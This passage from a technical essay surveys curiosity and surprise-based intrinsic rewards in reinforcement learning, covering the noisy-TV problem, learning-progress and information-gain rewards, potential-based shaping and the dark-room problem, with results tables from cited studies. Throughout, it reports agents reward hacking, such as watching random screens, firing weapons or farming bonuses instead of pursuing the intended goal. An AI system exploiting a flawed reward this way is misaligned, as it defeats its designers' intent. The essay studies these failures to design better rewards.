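Suppose a robot is rewarded for its prediction error and stands between a corridor of 100 new squares and a screen that shows fresh random bits at every step. The robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it visits each square and nothing afterwards, because its model has then learned that square. The best prediction for each bit on the screen is one half, which always has a squared error of 0.25, so the robot gets a reward of 0.25 per bit at every step for as long as it watches.

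| Steps available | Reward from the corridor | Reward from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 250 |

Over 1,000 steps, the screen yields two and a half times as much reward as the corridor, although the model learns nothing from it. Discounting only delays the problem. At γ = 0.99, the unexplored corridor is worth about 63 and watching the screen forever is worth 25, but once 28 or fewer new squares are left, the screen is worth more.

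A robot that could plan perfectly would walk the corridor, return, and watch the screen for the remaining 800 steps, earning a total reward of 300. But a policy learns from repetition. A second walk down the corridor earns nothing, while a second session at the screen earns another 250, so training has far more chances to reinforce watching than walking.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) sets up a small version of this choice in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in the left half of the grid, while in the right half it is random on every visit. The agent starts just inside the random half and takes 35,000 steps. Agents rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the left half within the first few thousand steps. At the end, their models' average error on the left half was 7.11, compared with 2.35 for models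 trained on random movement.

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, so the curious agents' models were no better than a guess on the half of the grid they could have learned. The layout favours random movement, as Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge, because the grid has no walls and an aimless agent wanders into the left half anyway. Even so, a reward meant to improve the model made it much worse. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about agents built on language models, describes the problem as a well-known difficulty with this kind of reward.

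### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

One remedy is to choose features that leave out the noise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for its error in predicting every pixel would keep watching the leaves indefinitely, although they don't affect it. They argue that good features should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as another driver's car, and omit everything else.

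A network learns these features by training to infer, from two consecutive images, which action the agent took between them. It first reduces each image to a list of features and then compares the two lists. Moving leaves don't help identify the action, so training does not push the network to represent them. The forward model predicts only these features, and the agent's reward is the error in that prediction.

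The researchers tested the method in a nine-room Doom maze, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away by the shortest route, agents without a curiosity reward failed, while curious agents succeeded whether their curiosity reward was the error in predicting pixels or in predicting features. From 350 steps away, the pixel agents never succeeded, and the feature agents succeeded in about two-thirds of runs. The researchers then covered 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The feature agents still got a perfect score, but the pixel agents struggled.

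They also trained agents with random numbers in place of the curiosity reward, and none of those agents found the vest. The extra reward evidently has to depend on what the agent has just experienced.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying limited how much of the game it could see. It stopped short of a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Curiosity can also fail when the reward runs out, as well as when the agent fixates on noise. On the third level, further training made the agent worse, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. It had reached a point it couldn't get past and had already learned to predict what came before, so it received almost no reward and its policy decayed.

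### Playing games without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. During training, they hid the game score from the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score. Without the signal, dying only returned the agent to the start of the game, which its model already predicted well.

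Agents using Pathak and colleagues' features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%. In *Mario*, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing *Pong* against each other kept up rallies so long that the game's emulator broke down.

Some agents did worse than random play, a weak baseline, in games such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win.

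They attribute the successes to game designers, who lead players through a game by continually giving them something new. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times. Curiosity and the score therefore reward much the same behavior. If this is right, the results are evidence about games at least as much as about curiosity, since office buildings and chemical plants aren't designed so that overcoming difficulties leads to something new.

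### A television with a remote control

Pathak and colleagues' white noise stayed on whatever the agent did. Their filter fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on a television, because a change in the picture between two observations means the agent probably pressed the button. To detect the change, the network has to represent something about the picture in each observation separately, so its features now include which picture is showing. The forward model can't predict the next picture, so every press earns a reward.

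Burda and colleagues tested this in another nine-room maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it, plus a curiosity reward. Agents without the curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with it typically learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak and colleagues' features and with those of an untrained network. With enough training, some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal's own reward may have helped, since an agent that reached the goal by chance then had a reason to leave the television.

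Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe that agent as switching channels forever, which overstates the result. In their own experiments, they trained agents, including curious ones that used Pathak and colleagues' method, in randomly generated mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10 and sent the agent to a new starting point. A television filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The table gives average scores in mazes where the agent never started close to the goal.

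| Television | No curiosity | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Noise that changes at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Noise that changes when the agent chooses | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 pictures, changed when the agent chooses | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 pictures, changed when the agent chooses | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 pictures, changed when the agent chooses | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Curiosity raised the agent's score when there was no television and lowered it with every kind of television, though only slightly when the agent controlled the noise. A television with just three pictures still lowered the score, because the agent couldn't predict which picture would come next even after seeing them all. Constant noise also lowered the score, which the filter should have prevented, so Pathak and colleagues' success with white noise may not carry over to every maze.

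Curiosity causes only part of the damage. In an easier set of mazes, the televisions cut the score of agents without curiosity from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, presumably because a quarter of what they saw was now useless. A fair test therefore needs to include an agent without curiosity that sees the same television.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured exploration in a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. Agents using Pathak and colleagues' features visited 91% of the cells. The researchers then added a control that, when set above zero, froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Coverage fell to 13%. An agent that set this control at random would spend about half its time frozen, so some loss was likely for any method. But the best of the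 seven methods lost only about an eighth of its coverage, while the method using Pathak and colleagues' features lost 86%.

### Noise the agent makes for itself

This can happen even when the designer hasn't added a television. When Savinov and colleagues removed the goal's reward from their mazes, agents rewarded for prediction error learned to fire their weapon until they ran out of ammunition. Firing was one of the standard actions, and its effects on the picture were hard to predict. The table gives a score for how much of the maze the agents covered.

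| Agent | With firing | Without firing |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Savinov and colleagues' bonus | 475 | 492 |

Savinov and colleagues reward an agent for observations that take more than a few steps to reach from those it remembers. The view after a shot is only one step away, so it earns no bonus. The coverage of agents rewarded for prediction error rose early in training, then fell well below that of agents with no reward. Removing the firing action barely helped. From videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that these agents then stayed near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole picture.

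Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in the games of their large-scale study, but they did in later experiments, reported in the paper on random network distillation. The Atari games in those experiments sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, a common way to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a curiosity reward learned to go back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, a repeated action could decide which room it ended up in, which no model could predict. The agent scored 400, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity scored 2,497. In *Venture*, however, the same curiosity reward raised the score from 0 to 1,712.

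An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on random events and still score well, so a game's score can be a misleading measure of exploration. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in *Bank Heist*, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. A curious agent learned to drive in and out continually, dropping dynamite that exploded at moments it couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared right under the car, while the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the noise from the reward, the agent explored more of the maze but scored worse.

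### Why this is not model exploitation

An agent that exploits a forward model and an agent that watches a television both do well because a model is wrong, so the two failures are easy to confuse. The table compares the robot that learned to push at a blocked passage with the robot that watched the television.

| | Blocked passage | Random screen |
|---|---|---|
| Return the robot expects | 0.9 | 0.25 per step |
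| Return it gets in the real environment | 0 | 0.25 per step |
| Effect of a perfect forward model | The robot walks to the dock | The robot still watches the screen |

The robot correctly estimates the reward it gets at the screen, but the reward itself is flawed. The designer wanted exploration and rewarded prediction error instead, so this is a case of reward hacking. Comparing expected and actual return won't reveal the flaw, but the designer can measure how much of the maze the robot covers or how well its model predicts a fixed set of test states.

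A better model can even make the problem worse. Burda and colleagues point out that with a perfect model, the expected reward for each transition is its entropy. With such a model, the robot would receive nothing in the corridor and 0.25 per step at the screen, so noise would be its only source of reward.

The robot can also get this reward from noise it creates itself. Suppose it has a coin that it can toss. Once the model has learned that heads and tails are equally likely, each toss gives a reward of 0.25. The robot expects that reward and gets it, so this is the same failure as at the screen. Coins are worse for the designer in one respect, because the robot can carry one everywhere, so keeping the robot away from televisions won't help.

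However, acting at random is not enough to earn the reward, because the forward model receives the action as an input. If the robot picks left by chance, the model still correctly predicts the square on the left. The outcome has to be uncertain even when the action is given, as with a coin toss or a game that sometimes ignores the player's latest move.

The boundary is less clear when the agent produces something complicated but not random. Bullet marks on a wall, for example, may follow exact rules that a small network can't learn. A better model would then remove the reward for shooting, just as it would remove a false shortcut from an imagined corridor. The shooting is still not model exploitation, because the agent really does earn the prediction error it expects, but the designer could fix either the model or the reward. With a larger model, the agent might just look for something harder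 to predict.

Both failures can occur together if a curious agent plans ahead. Suppose the robot uses a learned model to forecast its prediction errors, and the model forecasts an error of 0.8 per step behind a certain door. The robot goes through and finds an ordinary room that it already predicts perfectly, so it receives no reward. The forecast was too high, and the robot chose the door because of that mistake, which is model exploitation. If the robot then turns to a flickering lamp in the room and gets exactly the error it expected, the forecast is accurate, and only a different reward would make the robot leave the lamp.

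## Paying an agent for learning instead of error

Once a model has learned how often a lamp flickers, it learns nothing from further flickers, but its prediction error stays high. Researchers have therefore proposed rewarding the agent for what the model learns. But learning is harder to measure than error, and a poor measure gives the agent a new way to earn reward from noise.

### Progress on the latest observation

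Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in prediction. Mavor-Parker and colleagues recount that in 2007, Oudeyer and Kaplan also treated falling error as a sign that something is interesting. The simplest version rewards the agent for how much the model's error on the latest transition drops after the model trains on that transition once.

This reward is flawed because the robot can keep earning it by watching the randomly opening door, even when the model's predictions don't improve. Suppose the model stores a single number for the door, and each look moves that number a tenth of the way towards what the robot saw (1 for open, 0 for shut). The distance shrinks to 0.9 of what it was, and the squared error to 0.81. The robot therefore earns 19% of its prediction error at every look, forever. If the stored number is 0.5, the best possible prediction, the robot still earns 0.0475.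 But the updated model would do slightly worse on a fresh look at the door, with an average error of 0.2525 instead of 0.25, because the update moved its number away from 0.5 towards the last thing the robot saw.

In a neural network, an update for one situation also affects others, so the link to prediction error is looser. Bhaskara and Wang tested one-step progress in their half-random grid. The model's final error on the learnable half was 2.94, far lower than with prediction error as the reward but higher than with random movement, which did better on four of the five random seeds. The result shows that one-step progress is a poor measure of learning, but not that rewarding progress is generally worse than moving at random, because the open grid favours random movement.

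### Three better baselines

Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures progress on observations that the model has not yet trained on. The agent updates its forward model at intervals. Between updates it earns

r = g(o, a) − log(current error),

where g is a second network that predicts the logarithm of the error the previous version of the model would have made after observation o and action a. The second network learns from a queue of recent errors. At the random door, the expected error and the current error are both 0.25, so the reward is zero.

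Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with Gaussian noise, that this reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the model's parameters, and is zero when no information is gained. The proof sets only a lower limit on the reward, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a large information gain. They also prove that comparing the current model with a single earlier one can give a negative reward for informative data, which is why they use an expected error.

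One test of the reward used pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, the agent visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. In both cases it visited more states than the other methods tested. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states visited slightly more.

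Bhaskara and Wang's own method, Curiosity-Critic (2026), starts from the total improvement over a whole training run. Suppose the error on a square is 0.8 when the robot visits it, and later training lowers it to 0.5, 0.2 and finally 0.1. The drops of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.7, which is the error at the visit minus the final error. The agent can therefore earn

r = current error − error that will remain after training.

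The second term is unknown in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain just after each update. Setting the term to zero gives the ordinary curiosity reward, and setting it to the latest error after an update gives one-step progress. The table shows the results in the grid, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of time spent there late in training |
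|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Current error minus the true remaining error | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Using the critic network's estimate gave nearly the same result as using the true remaining error, which a designer would not normally know. The estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit bonus's poor result to time wasted on random cells. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents moving at random spent even more of their late training there and ended with less than half the error.

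The grid also makes the error unusually easy for the critic to predict. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every pixel, its error is the same whichever random pattern appears. Suppose instead that noise produces an error of 1 half the time and 3 the other half, and that the critic learns the average, 2. The reward should then be −1 or 1 equally often and average zero. But the method replaces negative rewards with zero, so the agent receives an average reward of 0.5 per step from noise.

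Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise itself. Their network predicts both the next observation and a variance σ², and the agent earns

r = squared error − ησ²,

where η sets how much to subtract. In its basic form, the training loss is ½(squared error/σ²) + ½ log σ². It is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error the model makes in that situation. At the door, σ² settles at 0.25, and with η = 1 the average reward is zero. But the estimate can also absorb error that the model could still remove. If the model wrongly predicts 0.8 for the door, its average error is 0.34, and a fully trained variance estimate would also be 0.34. The method therefore works only if the predictions improve faster than the variance estimate catches up with their errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation, and that noise estimates may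 be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

In small grid mazes, a source of noise that the agent could switch on greatly reduced the number of states that ordinary curious agents visited, but it barely affected their agents. Their agents also did better than the other agents in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* when one action brought up random photographs. In those games they set η to 2, which makes the average reward for well-estimated noise negative. At the door, the average reward would be −0.25 per look, which gives the agent a reason to avoid noise.

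### Information gain

A more principled reward measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Knowledge-seeking agents are theoretical agents that have no other goal. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe agents that hold a set of hypotheses about how their environment works. Hypothesis ν has a weight w_ν, the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's overall prediction is

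ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e).

The Shannon agent receives a reward of −log ξ(e), which is high when an observation is improbable. The information-seeking agent receives the entropy of the weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards, so it is rewarded for becoming more certain which hypothesis is true. The table gives average rewards in bits.

| What the robot observes | Shannon reward | Information gain |
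|---|---|---|
| Side passage, equally likely blocked or clear, first look | 1 | 1 |
| The same passage, second look | 0 | 0 |
| A toss of a coin that is known to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| First toss of a coin that is equally likely fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.31 |

On average, the Shannon reward is the information gain plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. For the last coin, the noise is half a bit, because the coin has an even chance of being fair. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise is zero because, as Aslanides and colleagues explain, the agent can be unsure of the next observation only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both agents eventually act optimally in all deterministic computable environments, but noise distracts the Shannon agent from telling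 environments apart.

Laurent Orseau, who proposed the Shannon agent in 2011, acknowledged that it might stare at a detuned television forever in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) then proposed the information-seeking agent, and showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

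No practical agent can keep a weight for every possible environment. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler model that combines fixed features of the state and action with uncertain coefficients. For a single coefficient with variance v and observation noise with variance n, an observation gives an information gain of ½ log₂(1 + v/n) bits. If n is 1 and v starts at 1, the first observation gives half a bit and the eleventh about 0.06 bits. The formula doesn't contain the observed value, so a planner can calculate the gain before acting.

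Planning also lets the agent pass through uninformative states to reach informative ones, which a bonus for the next step alone doesn't encourage. Schultheis and colleagues found that in three simulated control tasks, including a pendulum, planned exploration produced an accurate model sooner than one-step bonuses for prediction error or information gain did.

### Disagreement and random networks

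In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. They reward the agent for ensemble disagreement, the same quantity that offline methods subtract from reward. At the random door, this reward falls to zero once every model predicts 0.5. An error shared by all the models does a different kind of harm here than in offline methods. If every model wrongly predicts that the side passage is blocked, the robot earns nothing for checking.

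Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't predict what happens next. A network with fixed random weights, f, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, f̂, learns to reproduce that list. The reward for reaching s′ is

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The same picture always produces the same list, so the second network can learn the lists for a television that shows three pictures, even in random order. It still makes errors when the television keeps showing new pictures. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the model's final error was 2.22 when the networks received the agent's position and 6.84 when they received the changing pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that random photographs trapped these agents in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*.

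Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that the reward can also miss a new connection between familiar sights. Suppose the robot knows what the door looks like open and shut, but has never pressed the button that opens it. Pressing the button teaches the robot what the button does, but earns no reward because the robot has already seen the door both open and shut.

Hou and colleagues included several of these rewards in their mountain-car test, which has an optional noise control. The table gives the percentage of cells the agents visited.

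| Reward | Without noise control | With noise control |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Disagreement was clearly better without noise. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead with noise is uncertain because its coverage varied by about 15 points across five runs. The low score for subtracting noise contrasts with the good results Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported, so that method may depend heavily on the task or its settings. In Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very rare, it began scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

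### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can also limit the damage from a bad measure of learning. The method is to choose a number φ for each situation, called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in it:

bonus = γφ(next situation) − φ(current situation)

Suppose φ is 5 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. Walking up to the television earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each further step there earns 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. After discounting, the rewards for staying forever add up to −4.5, which cancels the reward for arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this kind never change which policies are best.

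Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced in training, so that it can represent knowledge as well as location. The potential might be the number of different squares the robot has visited. Over a run of N steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave

γᴺφ(end of run) − φ(start of run).

The potential's starting value is the same for every policy the agent could choose at that moment, so only its final value can favor one policy over another. If the potential can never fall and has an upper limit, its remaining increases must eventually become negligible. So for any chosen margin, there is a time after which the policy with the highest combined reward has a real return within that margin of the best.

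The guarantee holds only if the potential is bounded and never decreases. All runs must also have the same length, or the agent must receive the rest of the bonus when a run ends early. The agent may first be distracted for a long time, because the proof sets no limit on this. The guarantee covers only policies that maximize the combined reward, and training may fail to find one. It protects only the task's own reward. If the agent explores without a task, every policy is equally good by that standard, so the guarantee does not constrain where the agent goes.

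Lidayan and colleagues prove a stronger result for training that chooses a whole learning algorithm instead of a single policy. In that setting, any potential based on past experience leaves the best algorithm unchanged, even without a limit or steady growth. No other form of bonus can guarantee this in every environment.

Prediction error can't serve directly as the potential for an ordinary policy, because it rises when the agent watches television and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model. The other is the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test transitions, smoothed over time. The designer can update the fixed model and the test set only between runs.

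They tried this in a row of eight states, with the task's reward at one end and, near the other, a "television" that moved the agent at random between two states when watched. With a large enough ordinary curiosity reward, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no real return. With the converted bonus, it found the task's reward sooner than an agent with no bonus. However, the researchers had set the unfamiliarity values by hand and made them higher in the half of the row that contained the reward. The accuracy bonus also helped on its own, which is better evidence for the method.

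In the mountain-car task, an agent received a bonus for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When the potential was based on the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

### Three hard cases

Even a perfect measure of learning would reward a robot for endlessly watching a television with unlimited channels, each showing a different fixed picture. The model can memorize each picture in a few looks, so, unlike with random static, the robot learns something from every channel. Lidayan and colleagues note that novelty bonuses fail with an endless supply of unique channels, and that information gain can distract an agent wherever there are many irrelevant things to learn. The random photographs in Hou and colleagues' experiments were an easier test, because the agent had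 no way to predict which photograph would come next. A potential based on accuracy doesn't reward watching the channels if the test set leaves them out, but someone has to decide which transitions to include.

Forgetting creates another endless source of reward. Suppose each time the robot studies one of two rooms, the model's error there falls from 0.8 to 0.1, while its error for the other room rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A robot that alternates between the rooms makes one-step progress of 0.7 on every visit, although the total error stays at 0.9. Curiosity-Critic also gives it 0.7, the current error of 0.8 minus the 0.1 that remains after an update. The sum from which Bhaskara and Wang derive their reward doesn't prevent this, because every return to a room adds another visit that starts with a high error.

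Counting each room only once would fix the problem, since a gain of 0.7 in one room would cancel a loss of 0.7 in the other. Rewarding the robot only when it beats its best accuracy so far also works, but then it gets no reward for relearning what it has forgotten and needs again.

The opposite problem arises when learning is valuable but slow. Suppose a panel of lights follows a complicated rule that reveals when the door will open, and the model needs 10,000 looks to learn it. Until then, the model predicts 0.5 for every light, with an error of 0.25, just as it would for random lights. Learning Progress Monitoring gives the robot no reward during that time, so it leaves. A reward for ordinary prediction error would keep it there long enough to learn the rule.

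Curiosity-Critic has the same problem, because its critic learns that an error of 0.25 remains after every update. Bhaskara and Wang describe a loop that corrects the critic when it underestimates noise, in which the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data. If the critic overestimates the noise, the agent gets no reward and stays away, so neither the critic nor the model gets the data that would correct it. Some random movement, which their agents used for 30% of their steps, would occasionally bring the robot back.

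Exact information gain can detect such learning before predictions improve. Suppose the lights follow one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and each look eliminates half of those remaining. The robot gains one bit per look for ten looks, even though its prediction for the next light stays at fifty-fifty until it has found the rule. A neural network has no such list, and the method fails if the true rule isn't on the list.

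The table applies the formulas to all three cases. The entries are deductions, not experimental results.

| Reward | Does the robot keep earning from endless new pictures? | Does it earn again for relearning? | Does it earn before slow learning improves its predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step progress | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also from real noise |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Yes | Only if the network that predicts past errors forgets too | No |
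| Curiosity-Critic | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Error minus estimated noise | Yes, unless it mistakes new pictures for noise | Yes | Very little |
| Exact information gain | Yes | No, because exact beliefs keep all past evidence | Yes, if the true rule is among the hypotheses |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | Yes, if the models forget differently | No, once the models agree |
| Random network distillation | Yes | Yes, if the trained network forgets | Only while the sights are new |
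| Potential based on best accuracy so far | No, if the test set leaves them out | No | No |

### What the knowledge is for

Better estimates could fix some of these failures. An agent rewarded for watching a random door has mistaken noise for learning, and an agent rewarded twice for learning the same room has counted the same knowledge twice. An agent that abandons the panel of lights has also made an estimation error, but no method can avoid this error completely, because a complicated enough rule looks like noise for as long as anyone is likely to watch.

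The endless channels are different because the agent's estimate is correct. The agent is learning, but the designer has rewarded learning whether or not it is useful. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra return a perfect learner can expect from what it has observed. In one of their examples, a caterpillar is on a weed that yields 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of yielding 150 per step and otherwise yields nothing, and the caterpillar loses 5 units each time it moves between the plants. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed has a return of 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is bare has an expected return of about 600.

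Finding out about the bush gives the agent 0.47 bits of information on average and raises its expected return by 180. An agent rewarded for information would instead find out which of two equally likely pictures a television channel shows, because that gives it one bit, even though it doesn't raise its expected return. To rank the two correctly, the designer has to specify what the agent might later need to do, but intrinsic rewards are most attractive when the designer can't specify that.

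## Paying an agent for accurate prediction

A designer can also reverse the curiosity reward, so that the agent earns it when its predictions come true. Besides learning to predict better, the agent can then become more accurate by going somewhere easy to predict or by making the world easier to predict. This can happen even where the reward seems sensible, such as for a robot that should keep its balance or a forecaster that should be right.

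### The dark room

The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave it. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep their surprise low. Critics object that an animal acting this way should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debate this dark-room problem in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

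Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. Suppose one robot learns the probability of light from its room, while another is built to expect light with probability 0.9. The table gives their average surprise in bits per step.

| Room | Learned expectation | Built-in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 3.32 |
| Lit nine steps in ten | 0.47 | 0.47 |
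| Always lit | 0 | 0.15 |

The second robot's expectation gives it a strong reason to leave the dark, which the first robot lacks. But the second robot does best in a room that is always lit, which may be just as empty, and its expectation doesn't give it anything to do there.

Friston's answer therefore needs richer expectations, which he attributes to evolution and learning. Most animals, unlike those that live in caves, don't expect darkness. Thornton objects that these expectations then explain most of the behavior. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in view, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and ends up filming a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and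 flees.

A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to supply the expectations. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) describes a derivation that sets log p, the logarithm of the expected probability, equal to the ordinary task reward, so that minimizing −log p maximizes that reward. The robot leaves the dark room, but only because the designer has moved the goal from the reward into the expectations, where a badly chosen goal does just as much harm.

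*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises a similar objection about people. Expecting a feast counts as optimistic only for someone who wants a feast, so a theory meant to do without desires still relies on them under another name. The paper also points out that people often try to prevent what they predict. For example, someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to watch them. An agent rewarded for accuracy has the opposite incentive. If it predicts that its battery will run out, it gains by letting that happen.

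Another reply is that exploring raises surprise now but lowers it later. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, derives this from minimizing free energy over longer sequences of actions. Sun and Firestone answer that the result depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which the theory doesn't specify. Even a robot that looked far ahead would lose this reason to leave the dark room once it had learned everything useful about the building.

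### Where minimizing surprise works

In some environments, an agent has to work to keep things predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents with

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the new state s under a model fitted to the states visited so far in the same run. This model estimates how common each state is instead of what follows an action, so it isn't a forward model, but it creates the same incentive to seek predictable situations.

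In *Tetris*, falling blocks fill the board in ever-changing patterns unless the player clears them. Without seeing the game's own reward, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing. In two *Doom* levels, agents learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself and stop at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built varied piles of blocks in *Tetris* and jumped off the cliff.

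Berseth and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' states were relative to those of an agent acting at random. Positive numbers mean more variety than random play.

| Game | Surprise-minimizing agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| *Tetris* | −11.9 | 1.5 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| *Berzerk* | −2.9 | 17.2 |

In the Doom levels and *Tetris*, random play produces about as much variety as novelty seeking, and an agent needs skill to reduce that variety. In *Berzerk*, random play is nearly as orderly as surprise minimization, so the reward gives the agent little to learn. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

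Surprise minimization can also fail when predictable states exist but are hard to find. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between runs. The agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until it also received a bonus for visiting rare states. It then learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in a run but much less later.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the same surprise-minimizing reward in a noisy environment and a static one. In the noisy one, the agent caught randomly moving butterflies, which left fewer things moving. In the static one, a maze, it stood still. An agent rewarded for maximizing surprise found the maze's exit but avoided catching butterflies.

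One remedy is an agent that chooses before each run whether to maximize or minimize surprise. It learns to favor the choice that changes the variety of its states most compared with random play. The agent consistently found the exit. But on a small butterfly field, both choices changed the variety by about the same amount, so the agent had little basis for choosing between them.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose a single reward instead:

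information gain − λ × (randomness that remains when the dynamics are known).

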